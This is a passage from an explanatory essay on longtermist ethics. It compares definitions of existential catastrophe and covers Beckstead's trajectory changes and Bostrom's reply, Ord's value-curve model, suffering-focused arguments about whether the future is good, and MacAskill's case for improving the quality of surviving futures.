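The left side is the loss from the event, and the bracket on the right is the loss from extinction. The number α is the minimum fraction of the extinction loss that qualifies. Greaves suggests 90%, but says 50% would also be reasonable. She thinks it is appropriate for the number to be somewhat arbitrary because the concept itself is vague.

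The formula uses extinction as its benchmark, so it identifies terrible events only if premature extinction would be terrible. Someone who doubts this, perhaps because they hold a person-affecting view or give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, might still regard a permanent totalitarian regime as a catastrophe. Greaves accepts that they would need a different benchmark and leaves open what it should be.

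The formula also drops the requirement of permanence. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them for their entire lives, with everything back to normal by 2200. If there were enough victims, the loss of expected value would be as large as the loss from extinction, so this would be an existential catastrophe under the formula even though it ended. She suggests we could require permanence to keep attention on more realistic cases.

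Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's potential, which Greaves concludes is best understood as expected value. She considers two alternatives. The first takes potential to be the value of the best future that is still possible. But hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, there would be a minute chance that a random quantum fluctuation would restore humanity atom by atom, so on this reading extinction would not reduce our potential. The second, which Ord raises in a note, measures potential by how well things would go if humanity acted as well as possible. This would not count many of the dictatorships we want to include as existential catastrophes, since humanity does not act well in those futures.

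A threshold for single events can also miss cumulative losses, even when losses are measured in expected value. If ten events in a row each destroy 20% of the remaining value, none comes close to the 50% threshold, but together they leave only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original value. Under this definition, no existential catastrophe has occurred unless we treat all ten as one event.

### Five futures

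The definitions agree about extinction but disagree more about better futures. The table gives each future's value as a percentage of the best possible one, with extinction at zero, and assumes that the last three societies have reached technological maturity and will never change. Because a loss of expected value depends on what we expected before, the last two columns give the answer for an optimist, who expected a value of 90%, and a pessimist, who expected 20%.

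| Future | Extinction only | Bostrom | Ord | Lost expected value: optimist | Lost expected value: pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (0%) | Yes | Yes, extinction | Yes, extinction | Yes, loses everything | Yes, loses everything |
| Unrecovered collapse (close to 0%) | No | Yes, permanent stagnation | Yes, unrecoverable collapse | Yes, loses nearly everything | Yes, loses nearly everything |
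| Stable dictatorship (5%) | No | Probably, flawed realization | Probably, unrecoverable dystopia | Yes, loses 94% | Loses 75%, so only if α is 50% |
| Free society (40%) | No | Unclear | Probably not | Loses 56%, so only if α is 50% | No, doubles in value |
| Free society (95%) | No | No | No | No, gains slightly | No, nearly five times the value |

The free society at 40% is the hardest case to classify. Bostrom's general definition covers any drastic loss of humanity's potential, and a loss of 60% could well be drastic. But a flawed realization achieves only a small part of the possible value, and 40% does not sound small. Ord's phrase "little or no value" does not fit it either. On the expected value approach, an optimist could count this society as an existential catastrophe and a pessimist could count it as an existential eucatastrophe, even if they agree about everything that will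 happen in it.

Under Forethought's much stricter threshold of a tenth of a percentage point, the dictatorship at 5% would count as survival, and preventing it would count as improving the quality of the future. On Bostrom's definition, preventing it would probably count as reducing existential risk. People can therefore disagree about whether to prioritize survival or quality and still recommend the same project.

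The choice of definition can also reverse what maxipok recommends. Suppose we must choose between two plans. Plan A is certain to lead to the free society at 40%. Plan B has a 70% chance of leading to the free society at 95% and a 30% chance of leading to the dictatorship at 5%. Plan B has the higher expected value, at 68% (0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 5%) compared with 40% for Plan A.

If the society at 40% is OK and the dictatorship is not, plan A has a 100% chance of an OK outcome and plan B has a 70% chance, so maxipok recommends plan A. If the society at 40% is a catastrophe, plan A has no chance of an OK outcome, so maxipok recommends plan B. If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, maxipok ranks the plans equally. A small change in the threshold for an OK outcome can therefore affect maxipok's recommendation more than a large change in the value of the outcomes.

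Raising the standard for an OK outcome does not solve this problem in general. If only futures worth at least 90% were OK, maxipok would select plan B in this case. But it would also rank a 1% chance of the society at 95%, with extinction otherwise, above the certainty of a society at 89%.

Several later proposals try to reduce the confusion. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever we mean extinction, and the forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* repeats their advice. Another post, *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, goes further, arguing that some longtermist assumptions began as rules of thumb but became fixed in the vocabulary, which now discourages people from thinking in terms of expected value.

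MacAskill and Assadi propose a different category, "grand challenges", in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They define these as events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%, and suggest that people who care impartially about all times should work on them. Governing space settlement and deciding the rights of digital minds might both qualify. This threshold is far lower than any that Greaves considers, and it applies to improvements as well as losses. But people who use it have to estimate how much each decision would change the value of the future, and maxipok required much less of that work.

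## Beckstead's trajectory changes and Bostrom's reply

The philosopher Nick Beckstead wrote about lasting changes too small to count as existential catastrophes before MacAskill and Assadi did. He raised the issue in May 2013, in his doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University and in a blog post. When Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed him that July for *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, he had recently become a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group that Bostrom directed. Beckstead accepted most of Bostrom's premises but doubted one step near the end of the argument.

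### Proximate benefits, faster development and trajectory changes

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, uses "the world's development trajectory" to mean a rough summary of how the future will unfold. He suggests imagining a set of graphs, each tracking one thing over time, such as how rich people are, how happy they are, how far science has advanced, or how well things are going overall.

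A good act can do three kinds of good. Proximate benefits are fairly quick and predictable, such as a child's better life after someone cures her blindness. The same act may also speed up development. The child grows up, works and learns, and her country's economy grows very slightly faster, so the world reaches each point on the same trajectory a little sooner. Finally, the act may cause a trajectory change, which alters the trajectory itself. Beckstead counts preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme example. The destruction of a dolphin species that people really loved would be a much smaller, harmful one.

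To tell a trajectory change from faster development, we have to ask what would have happened otherwise. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have invented it later, so his main long-run effect was to bring it forward. Beckstead thinks the same is probably true of computers, candles and the printing press. By contrast, the specific group of men who negotiated the US Constitution could easily have written a different document, and the Constitution is now hard to amend. Christianity became a dominant religion with a particular moral code, parts of which still influence the world, and Beckstead thinks this could have gone otherwise. He therefore counts Paul's writing of his epistles as a trajectory change.

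These cases resemble what social scientists call path dependence. The QWERTY keyboard suited the makers of typewriters, many people learned to use it, and now everyone benefits from sharing the same layout. Another layout could easily have become standard, but switching today would be difficult. Beckstead's historical examples show that a contingent event can shape centuries, but his argument is about effects that last millions or billions of years.

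He also considers why people in the far future would not fix whatever we get wrong. He says we should usually assume that they could. But if their values have changed, they may not agree that there is a problem. And if a standard or convention has become entrenched, replacing it may take more effort than it is worth.

### The argument of the dissertation

Beckstead's main thesis is that, from a global perspective, it matters most to do what is best for the general trajectory of our descendants over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. He reasons that humanity may survive that long, and that if it may, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. He adds that some things humanity could do would shape the trajectory by more than a ridiculously small amount. Making the future one millionth better in expectation would be enough to count.

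"Matters" here refers only to good and bad consequences, and "our descendants" includes any valuable successors, whether or not they are *Homo sapiens*. The thesis is about the world's priorities, and the best choice for one person may differ. Beckstead says he is not highly confident in the thesis, but he thinks it could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it too little credence.

Most of the dissertation defends the step from a long future to a valuable one. Beckstead divides history into long periods, such as centuries, and makes four assumptions:

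- Additionality: a period in which people live good lives is better than one in which nothing of value happens.
- Period Independence: by and large, how much a period adds to the value of history does not depend on what happens in other periods.
- Temporal Impartiality: it does not depend on when the period occurs either.
- Risk Neutrality: the value of an uncertain prospect is its expected value.

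These assumptions leave open what makes a period go well, so people can accept them without being total utilitarians. Greaves and MacAskill therefore describe Beckstead as arguing from a somewhat broader set of assumptions than Bostrom did in 2003.

Beckstead gives humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of surviving for 100 trillion years. The expected length of the future is then at least 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion = 10 billion years, or 100 million centuries. If the average future century is at least as good as the past one, the future is worth at least 100 million times as much as the past century.

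Reducing existential risk by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries. For comparison, Beckstead imagines a dramatic worldwide victory that makes this century go twice as well. Its proximate benefits would be worth one extra century, a hundredth as much. Speeding up progress would gain decades at best. As with Bostrom's estimates, the total comes almost entirely from scenarios in which the risk per century eventually falls very low and stays there, but Beckstead needs only a one-in-ten-thousand chance that humanity lasts for 100 trillion years.

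Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should come first. Beckstead reached the same conclusion in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, which looks like an earlier plan for the dissertation, in a chapter called "The Case for Focusing on Existential Risk". In the finished version the chapter is called "The Case for Shaping the Far Future", and Beckstead explains there why he does not put existential risk first. The case for reducing existential risk works because a risk of x% takes x% off the expected value of the whole future, but other things might also change that value by some fraction. For example, if we taught the next generation slightly better moral values, they might pass on better social norms and political systems, which would improve the future even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same.

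Beckstead still called existential risk reduction "potentially the most attractive way" of influencing the distant future, partly because it helps even if we know very little about what is to come, but he did not think the size of the future established this.

His four assumptions also lead to a problem he could not solve. If every good period adds value, and adds no less however many came before it, there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. He argues that people who maximize expected value must then prefer any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, to any finite good. He calls this fanaticism. Putting a limit on value avoids fanaticism, but it requires extreme caution when very good outcomes are possible and makes the best choice today depend on how well things went in the distant past. Beckstead recommends using the four assumptions for finite outcomes and generally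 ignoring far-fetched infinite ones. He admits this is inconsistent, but points out that physicists used Niels Bohr's model of the atom for over a decade while knowing it was inconsistent, because they had nothing better.

### Replacing the last steps of the waste argument

Some effective altruists thought that Bostrom's argument had shown where they should give their money. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, addressed them directly. He sets out the argument in six steps, which run roughly as follows:

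1. Humanity's expected influence over the future is astronomically large.
2. If it is, the future has astronomically great expected value.
3. If the future has that much value, it matters most to maximize humanity's long-term potential.
4. We can expect some of our actions to reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount.
5. If potential matters most and some actions reduce existential risk by that much, the best action depends primarily on effects on existential risk.
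6. So the best action depends primarily on effects on existential risk.

Beckstead doubts step 5. The step would follow if reducing existential risk were the most effective way to increase humanity's potential, but the earlier steps don't compare it with other trajectory changes. Preventing extinction is clearly better than improving social norms in a way that makes the future one millionth better, but one problem being bigger than another is only a weak reason to work on it. We also need to know how much effort already goes into each problem, how tractable each one is and how much good additional resources would do.

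For example, suppose one project has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing an extinction that would otherwise happen, and another is certain to make the future one millionth better. The second is worth a thousand times as much in expectation, even though extinction is by far the bigger problem.

He therefore replaces the last three steps:

- 4′. We can expect some of our actions to change our development trajectory by more than a ridiculously small amount.
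- 5′. If potential matters most and some actions change the trajectory by that much, the best action depends primarily on effects on the trajectory.
- 6′. So the best action depends primarily on effects on the trajectory.

Beckstead calls the new conclusion "strictly more plausible" than the old one, though less focused. Preventing an existential catastrophe is one kind of trajectory change, so anyone who thinks that effects on existential risk matter most should also accept that effects on the trajectory do. But someone could accept the new conclusion and not the old one if they think that better values matter more than a lower risk of extinction. The new conclusion gives less guidance, because a person who accepts it still has to find out which trajectory changes are achievable, and reducing existential risk may turn out to be the best of them.

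### Broad and targeted strategies

Strategies for shaping the future range from very targeted, such as deflecting an asteroid, to very broad, such as promoting economic growth or educating talented young people. Telling powerful people about the importance of the far future falls in between. Beckstead thought that people who accepted the waste argument tended to prefer targeted strategies, but his own version of the argument made him more sympathetic to broad ones.

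Beckstead's reason is that small trajectory changes are hard to predict. We can list the largest existential risks and look for the best ways to reduce each one, but nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. The framers of the US Constitution could see that their decisions might have lasting effects, but they would have found it hard to predict exactly which provisions would be best. Beckstead thinks that the worse we are at predicting something, the less our plans should depend on specific predictions about it. So he suggests improving education, parenting, science and political systems, or spreading humanitarian values, in the hope of causing many small improvements that we cannot foresee.

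Unpredictability is a good reason to avoid detailed plans, but the case for broad work also depends on its unforeseen effects being good on average. This seems likely for some of Beckstead's examples, such as spreading humanitarian values, and less obvious for economic growth. He calls it "very subtle and speculative" to say how ordinary good works affect the trajectory. Targeted work, however, often depends on speculative plans with many steps, and we may have little idea whether we are making progress.

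In the dissertation, Beckstead estimates how much a broad strategy might matter through its side effects. Suppose that over the next 100 years there is a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that this kills everyone. If faster development shortened the period to 99 years and so cut the chance of war from 1% to 0.99%, existential risk would fall by 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Multiplied by 10 billion expected years, that equals 100 years, far more than the year gained directly. Beckstead admits that someone else might calculate a loss of 100 years, and claims only that the effects on risk are unlikely to cancel out.

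This way of thinking can lead to uncomfortable conclusions. Beckstead came to think that reducing suffering on factory farms matters much less, relative to other things, than he had believed, because it seemed to have little effect on the far future. He also found it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. But the same money usually saves many more lives in poor countries. Both conclusions depend on guesses about effects that, by his own account, nobody had carefully studied.

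### Better lives without more people

Many people reject the waste argument because they doubt that adding happy people to the world is good. In a later post, Beckstead offers them an argument that does not assume it is.

Beckstead starts with Parfit's resource depletion case, in which it seems obvious that the society should have conserved its resources, even though depleting them wasn't worse for any of the later people. People with person-affecting views generally accept that they need to explain this judgement. Beckstead relies on it without committing to an explanation, though he thinks it has something to do with the quality of life of many future people.

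He then says that if conservation affects 100 times as many people, it seems 100 times as important. He calls the general version of this the Principle of Scale. Suppose we can ensure that whoever occupies a certain position in the future has a better life than whoever would otherwise have occupied it. Other things being equal, doing this for N people is N times as good as doing it for one. He avoids describing this as "helping" N people because someone with a person-affecting view could reply that we don't help people by causing them to exist in place of others.

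If we can improve the quality of life for an overwhelming number of future people, doing so is far more important under the principle than any short-term benefit. Beckstead admits to some hand-waving here. The trajectory changes he has in mind include lasting inequality in resources after the development of advanced machine intelligence, and a scenario of Bostrom's in which evolutionary pressures lower the quality of life of all later generations.

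Someone with a strict person-affecting view can deny that conservation matters in Parfit's case, though few want to. Some philosophers would reject the principle because they think helping a person matters less when many people already exist. Beckstead has no argument that the principle still holds for enormous numbers, but he sees no compelling reason for it to fail, other than a dislike of its implications. The principle compares only numbers of people, so to show that it is very important to make everyone's life one millionth better, we would also have to assume that tiny benefits add up.

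For someone who accepts both the principle and a person-affecting view, the quality of the future matters far more than survival. On that combination of views, improving the lives of later generations is astronomically important, but it would be no loss if those generations never existed. Beckstead says his argument does not show that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important, though people who value additional lives can also accept the principle.

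### Bostrom's reply

Beckstead sent Bostrom a draft of the May 2013 post. Bostrom replied by email and suggested sharing his reply alongside the post, and Beckstead printed it below.

Bostrom first questions the value of a more plausible principle, since we can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until we arrive at something like "do what is best". He says a philosopher could stop there, "having achieved perfect sterility", but that finding a fruitful principle requires looking at the world as well as at our concepts. This is a fair criticism of the phrase "strictly more plausible". But Beckstead's principle is not empty, because following it means judging projects by their lasting effects, which most people do not do. And if maxipok's more specific advice depends on facts about the world, its supporters need to show that those facts hold.

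Bostrom then points out that existential catastrophe already includes many trajectory changes, because becoming permanently stuck in a "radically suboptimal state" counts as such a catastrophe. Beckstead and Bostrom therefore disagree only about lasting changes that are less than radical.

How much trajectory changes matter depends on which futures are likely. Bostrom says the concept of existential risk is more useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into two groups, very good and very bad. It is less useful if many roughly equally plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are, and we would then need a more complicated calculation. He gives two reasons for expecting something like two groups. Extinction is "quite dichotomous", and there is "a thought" that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible track over time.

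Convergence of this kind would make most differences between good futures temporary. For example, one civilization might produce 60% as much value per year as the best possible civilization, and another 80%. If the gap closes after a million years, the first civilization falls short of the second by only 0.02% of the value of the best possible billion-year future, compared with 20% if the gap never closes. Bostrom does not say in his reply how likely convergence is.

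Bostrom accepts that a more careful analysis would include effects that the simple concept leaves out. Reducing the probability of futures with negative value is obviously important. In some scenarios, global values and coordination might also vary more or less continuously, with correspondingly continuous effects on the long-term outcome. How much this matters depends partly on unsettled questions about what is valuable, so we also need a good way to handle moral uncertainty. He suggests aiming for a civilization that we could trust to resolve this uncertainty where it can and to find widely acceptable compromises where it can't. This goal has much in common with the broad improvements in wisdom that Beckstead favoured.

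Finally, Bostrom says that maxipok does not favour direct methods such as asteroid defence, because whether direct or indirect methods best reduce existential risk is a separate question. Beckstead added a note to the post to make this clear. Someone who follows maxipok could therefore work on education if they thought it was the best way to reduce existential risk, and someone who wants to improve the quality of the future could choose a very targeted project.

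Beckstead agreed that a key question is whether advanced civilizations could settle into many different stable states or whether those that survive long enough converge on something close to the best outcome. The more confident we are in convergence, the more useful the concept of existential risk is. But he argued that unless we are highly confident in convergence, the waste argument alone cannot make us confident that reducing existential risk matters more than other trajectory changes.

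Expected value supports Beckstead, though his argument may seem to demand too much certainty. If we are 90% sure that surviving civilizations converge, we should divide the value of a lasting improvement in quality by ten. An improvement that would otherwise be 50 times as cost-effective as the best work on existential risk is then still five times as cost-effective. High confidence in convergence can rule out most work on quality, but only if that work's initial advantage is smaller than the discount. Neither Bostrom nor Beckstead offered evidence in the exchange on the central empirical question of how likely convergence is.

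### A narrower meaning

Beckstead counted preventing existential catastrophe as a trajectory change, but many later writers do not. The definition discussed on the EA Forum's *Trajectory change* page is "a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future". One reader there concludes that existential risk reduction does not seem to qualify, but the page also lists it among the trajectory changes that longtermists work on.

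Taken literally, the definition might include preventing extinction. If the future would be good, a world that avoids extinction has more value at every later point than a world without people. The narrower reading requires the further assumption that humanity survives in both futures being compared.

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) makes this separation, with one part on trajectory changes and another on safeguarding civilization. William Kiely, commenting on the EA Forum page, recalls that the book counts a trajectory change as positive only if total welfare per year is higher. He finds this counterintuitive because he would also want to call a change positive if people accepted lower welfare for a few decades to prepare better for existential risks.

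In Beckstead's sense of "trajectory change", almost any longtermist can agree that trajectory changes matter most, including one who works only on preventing extinction. In the narrower sense, the same claim means that improving the futures in which we survive matters more than surviving, which Beckstead did not claim in 2013.

### Ord's four changes to a curve

It is easier to compare the two kinds of work if we can measure them in the same units. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, proposes a way to do this. He replaces Beckstead's collection of graphs with a single curve, v(t), which shows how much value humanity produces at each time t. The total value of the future is the area under the curve. If humanity lasts for another T years and produces v̄ units of value per year on average, then

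V = ∫ v(t) dt = v̄ × T,

where the integral runs from now until the end of humanity. The value of changing the trajectory is the area between the old curve and the new one.

For a classical utilitarian, the height of the curve at any time is the happiness at that time minus the suffering. Other people might include art, knowledge or the environment. The method requires only that value is roughly quantitative and that we can assign it to particular times and add it up. This excludes, for example, the view that values the average welfare of everyone who will ever live. Ord also gives value the same weight whenever it occurs.

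He describes four simple ways to change the curve. Here v₀ is value per year now, and v₁ is value per year at the end of humanity's future.

| Change | Effect on the curve | Added value |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement by d years | Moves left: v(t + d) | (v₁ − v₀) × d if the end date is fixed; −v₀ × d if the end also comes earlier |
| Speed-up by a factor s | Compresses horizontally: v(s × t) | (v₁ − v̄) × (1 − 1/s) × T if the end date is fixed; −v̄ × (1 − 1/s) × T if the end also comes earlier |
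| Gain of g | Moves up: v(t) + g | g × T |
| Enhancement by a factor m | Stretches vertically: m × v(t) | (m − 1) × v̄ × T |

The formulas for advancements and speed-ups are approximations for small changes.

An **advancement** brings every later stage forward by the same amount of time. Beckstead called this speeding up development. If humanity's end date is fixed, perhaps because of an asteroid, an advancement of one year skips a year at today's level and adds a year at the final level. If humanity produces 1 unit of value per year now and will produce 100 per year at the end, the advancement is worth 99 units, whether the future lasts a million years or a billion.

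If advancing progress by a year also brings humanity's end forward by a year, we lose a year at today's level and gain nothing in return. *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, published by Forethought, gives the example of a powerful technology whose discovery inevitably leads to extinction soon afterwards. If we discovered it a year sooner, we would also die out a year sooner.

A **speed-up** permanently increases the rate of progress, so that humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101. If the end date is fixed, humanity spends more time at the final level, which is good if that level is above average. If the end also comes earlier, humanity spends less time at every level, which is bad if the future is good overall. Ord suggests the agricultural and industrial revolutions as examples, but notes that an apparent speed-up may only bring forward a speed-up that would have happened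 anyway. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so its invention in any one place was probably an advancement rather than a speed-up.

A **gain** adds the same amount of value at every later time. Saving a species, an ecosystem or a work of art would be a gain if its value is proportional to how long it lasts. Beckstead's example of losing dolphins would then be the opposite, which Ord calls a loss.

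An **enhancement** increases value at every later time by the same proportion. If the values that guide humanity became fixed, improving them beforehand could be an enhancement. Beckstead's example of teaching the next generation slightly better morals fits this definition if the effects last.

Ord models work on near-term existential risk in the same way. If the work multiplies the probability of survival by p, it adds (p − 1) × v̄ × T, which has the same form as the value of an enhancement. He leaves out the current probability of survival because it reduces the value of every change by the same proportion.

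This matches the earlier arithmetic of P and K. Raising P from 0.80 to 0.81 multiplies the value of the future by 1.0125, and raising K from 0.50 to 0.51 multiplies it by 1.02. These two factors are enough to compare the changes, because the length of the future, one of the most uncertain quantities in the subject, cancels out.

The length does matter when we compare either of them with an advancement. In a million-year future with a long plateau of 100 units per year, multiplying the chance of survival by 1.000001 is worth about 100 units, roughly the same as the one-year advancement in the example above. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much more achievable, because advancing all of humanity by a year might take something like a year's work from everyone alive. He concludes that advancing progress can compete with existential risk reduction only through more complicated effects,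 for instance if defensive technologies advance faster than dangerous ones or if moral progress locks in better values. Beckstead's calculation about nuclear war relied on an indirect effect of this kind.

Ord also sees an advantage for existential risk reduction over enhancements. An enhancement is only permanent if nobody would have made the same improvement later, which he considers a serious challenge for many proposed examples. Preventing an existential catastrophe can much more easily have a permanent effect, because such a catastrophe is by definition irreversible, or nearly so. But an additional project to prevent one adds little if other people would have prevented it anyway.

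For simplicity, Ord treats the value of the future after a catastrophe as zero. In a note, he says that a catastrophe could leave up to about a tenth of the future's value and still count as existential. By this standard, permanently halving the future's value would not be an existential catastrophe. It would be the reverse of an enhancement, and preventing it would be worth as much as raising the probability of survival from 40% to 80%.

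## Views that put the quality of the future first

Ord's method puts survival and quality in the same units, but we still need a value for K, the expected value of the future if we avoid catastrophe. People who prioritize quality usually think either that K may be negative, so that helping humanity survive could do harm, or that K is positive but far lower than it could be.

### Futures with too much suffering

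The Sentience Institute, a think tank, distinguishes risks to the number of individuals in the long-term future from risks to how well their lives go. It proposes a "cautious longtermism", the view that we should make sure the future we would build is worth living in before we colonize the universe.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, had already made a more pessimistic case in essays such as *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011). He argued that settling space would be more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it. Settlers might, for example, spread wild animals to other planets or run simulations that contain suffering minds. He thought people who want to reduce suffering should work on making a spacefaring future more humane rather than on making sure it happens, but he did not conclude that people should try to stop space settlement.

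This kind of pessimism depends on how we weigh suffering as well as on what we predict, so two people can agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about whether humanity's survival is good. Suppose a future contains ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering. K is positive if both count equally, but negative if a unit of suffering counts twenty times as much as a unit of happiness.

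In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue that K is probably positive but very uncertain. They add up welfare across all beings and count new happy lives as good. They assume that nearly all the value of the future lies in scenarios where humanity or its successors colonize space, because most beings would exist in those scenarios.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine that a civilization like ours spreads to other planets. Most people seem to find their lives worth living. But for every human there are three or four farmed land animals, most of them on factory farms, and at least a hundred million insects and spiders. In their model, this future is good if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human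 gets a millionth of the weight under the first method but a thousandth under the second. Under the second method, small wild animals, whose lives may be mostly bad, therefore dominate the total. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also have little confidence in the model's other assumptions, and changing those could reverse the answer again.

Their main reason for optimism is that future people may share the values we would hold after careful reflection, or may care about things we consider neutral, but are much less likely to want exactly what we think is bad. If future people have powerful tools, most of what they do on purpose should therefore be good or neutral by our standards.

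Future people could still do great harm as a side effect. People developed factory farming because they wanted meat, and the animals' suffering was incidental. Future people might similarly create huge numbers of digital minds as tools and not care how those minds feel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that a little concern for such minds could do a lot of good. With the same resources, someone who deliberately creates happy minds would probably produce far more welfare than a careless owner of digital workers would produce suffering.

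This assumes some altruism survives. Competition might favour those who care only about their own power. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that patient altruists would also gather power as a means to their ends, and so might not fall behind. They report that Tomasik accepted the logic but warned against putting too much weight on theoretical arguments. He thought humane values have "only a mild degree of control in the present", and would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

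In Bostrom's argument for keeping options open, our wiser descendants could decide not to colonize space if doing so would be bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option is worth little. Descendants good enough to hold back for moral reasons would probably have colonized space in a fairly good way, and the indifferent or malicious agents who would run the worst futures would not hold back. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future whose value lies between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90% confidence, the option added only 0.07.

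They also give reasons to prevent extinction that apply even if K is negative. The aliens or other species that might take our place could colonize space in a worse way than we would. Work against pandemics and nuclear war also prevents catastrophes that would leave survivors, perhaps with worse values and in a reckless race for technology. They estimate that this second benefit is about half as large as that of avoiding extinction. This benefit does not apply to work on misaligned AI, which they think is more likely to kill everyone than to leave survivors. They conclude that reducing extinction risk is good on most views that judge acts by their consequences, and roughly neutral for people who care overwhelmingly about suffering.

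Anthony DiGiovanni replied in *A longtermist critique* (2021), which Pilz, Bergman and colleagues recommend alongside their own sceptical response to Brauner and Grosse-Holz. He first objects to treating happiness and suffering as amounts that cancel out. Suppose one world contains many people with wonderful lives and no suffering. A second world contains even more people whose lives consist only of suffering, plus people whose lives are barely worth living. If we add up welfare, the second world is better as long as there are enough of these barely good lives. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

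DiGiovanni thinks it is at least as plausible that no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently intense suffering. A large future would almost certainly contain some such suffering, so on this view K is negative even if nearly everyone is happy. He acknowledges that the view has its own unattractive implication, that a mediocre world is better than a near-utopia with a tiny chance of one terrible experience. He replies that tiny probabilities also cause problems for people who add up welfare in the ordinary way.

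He also thinks that K is lower than Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest even for people who do not give suffering special weight. Many longtermists believe that a good future needs all of several things, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and freedom. Suffering needs much less, so a civilization that got most things right but missed an important ingredient might produce little of what these longtermists value and plenty of what they oppose.

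DiGiovanni accepts that other colonizers could be worse than us, but he works out how much worse they would have to be to make our survival preferable. Let p be the probability that someone else colonizes space if we die out, and let x be how many times worse their colonization would be than ours. A person who thinks ours would be bad should prefer our survival only if x × p > 1. If p is 50%, their colonization would have to be more than twice as bad as ours. We know of only one species that might colonize space, so nobody has good evidence that others would be that much worse.

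He opposes increasing the risk of extinction because doing so would betray people with other values and could cause catastrophes short of extinction, and because he thinks we should be uncertain about ethics. He concludes that people with a range of moral views could cooperate on preventing astronomical suffering and improving the future in other ways.

Someone unsure whether K, the value of the future if humanity survives, is positive has a reason to put quality first. Raising K by 0.01 adds the same amount whether K starts above or below zero, but the value of raising P, the probability of survival, depends on K. Suppose P is 0.80 and K is equally likely to be 0.50 or −0.40, so its expected value is 0.05. Raising P by 0.01 then adds 0.0005 in expectation, a sixteenth of the 0.008 added by raising K by 0.01. This comparison ignores how hard each increase is to achieve, but doubts about whether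 the future will be good make work on its quality look better relative to work on survival.

### Good futures that could be much better

MacAskill argues for working on the quality of the future without assuming that the future may be bad. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he roughly estimates that we have a more than 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if we do, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. Such a future could still delight us. He thinks the world most people imagine as utopia might be only slightly better than today's, compared with how much better the best feasible futures would be.

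To compare the two problems, he asks what we would gain by solving each of them completely. With P = 0.80 and K = 0.10:

- Making survival certain would add (1 − P) × K = 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02.
- Raising the value of surviving futures to 100% would add P × (1 − K) = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

The second gain is 36 times as large as the first. Raising K from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk, since 0.80 × 0.125 = 1 × 0.10.

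The ratio depends heavily on the estimates. In the technical companion, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell give a range they consider reasonable. The table also includes MacAskill's main example.

| P | K | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best feasible quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
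| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

MacAskill suggests that people who give some weight to the extreme ratios should expect a higher ratio than their middle estimate. But the average ratio is a poor guide to what to do. If the first and last rows are equally likely, their ratios average about 4,900, yet the expected gain from solving the quality problem (about 0.65) is only about 7.5 times the expected gain from certain survival (about 0.088). Almost all of the expected gain from survival comes from the case where survival is in real doubt and the future is worth a lot. These figures assume that the best feasible future is worth the same in both cases. Forethought's overall estimate, a ratio of around 100, is therefore hard to assess without knowing how likely it thinks each row is.

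MacAskill also assumes that K is positive. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader argued that future people will be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neutral. Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, replied that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they did not think such futures were very unlikely or safe to ignore.

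In a note in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill explains why he concentrates on good futures. After allowing for uncertainty about ethics, he would give bad things such as suffering about four to ten times as much weight as good things such as happiness. But he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and he thinks risks of astronomical suffering are hard to reduce. He says he is far from certain. In the earlier example of a future with ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering, K would be positive at a weight of four and zero at a weight of ten.

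### What the factor of 36 does not show

The calculation gives the gain from solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. Suppose a grant could either remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe or close a thousandth of the gap in quality. The first would add 0.002 and the second 0.00072, so we should spend the money on survival, even though the quality problem is 36 times as large. Work on quality does more good only if the share of the quality gap it closes is more than 1/36 of the share of the risk that the same resources would remove.

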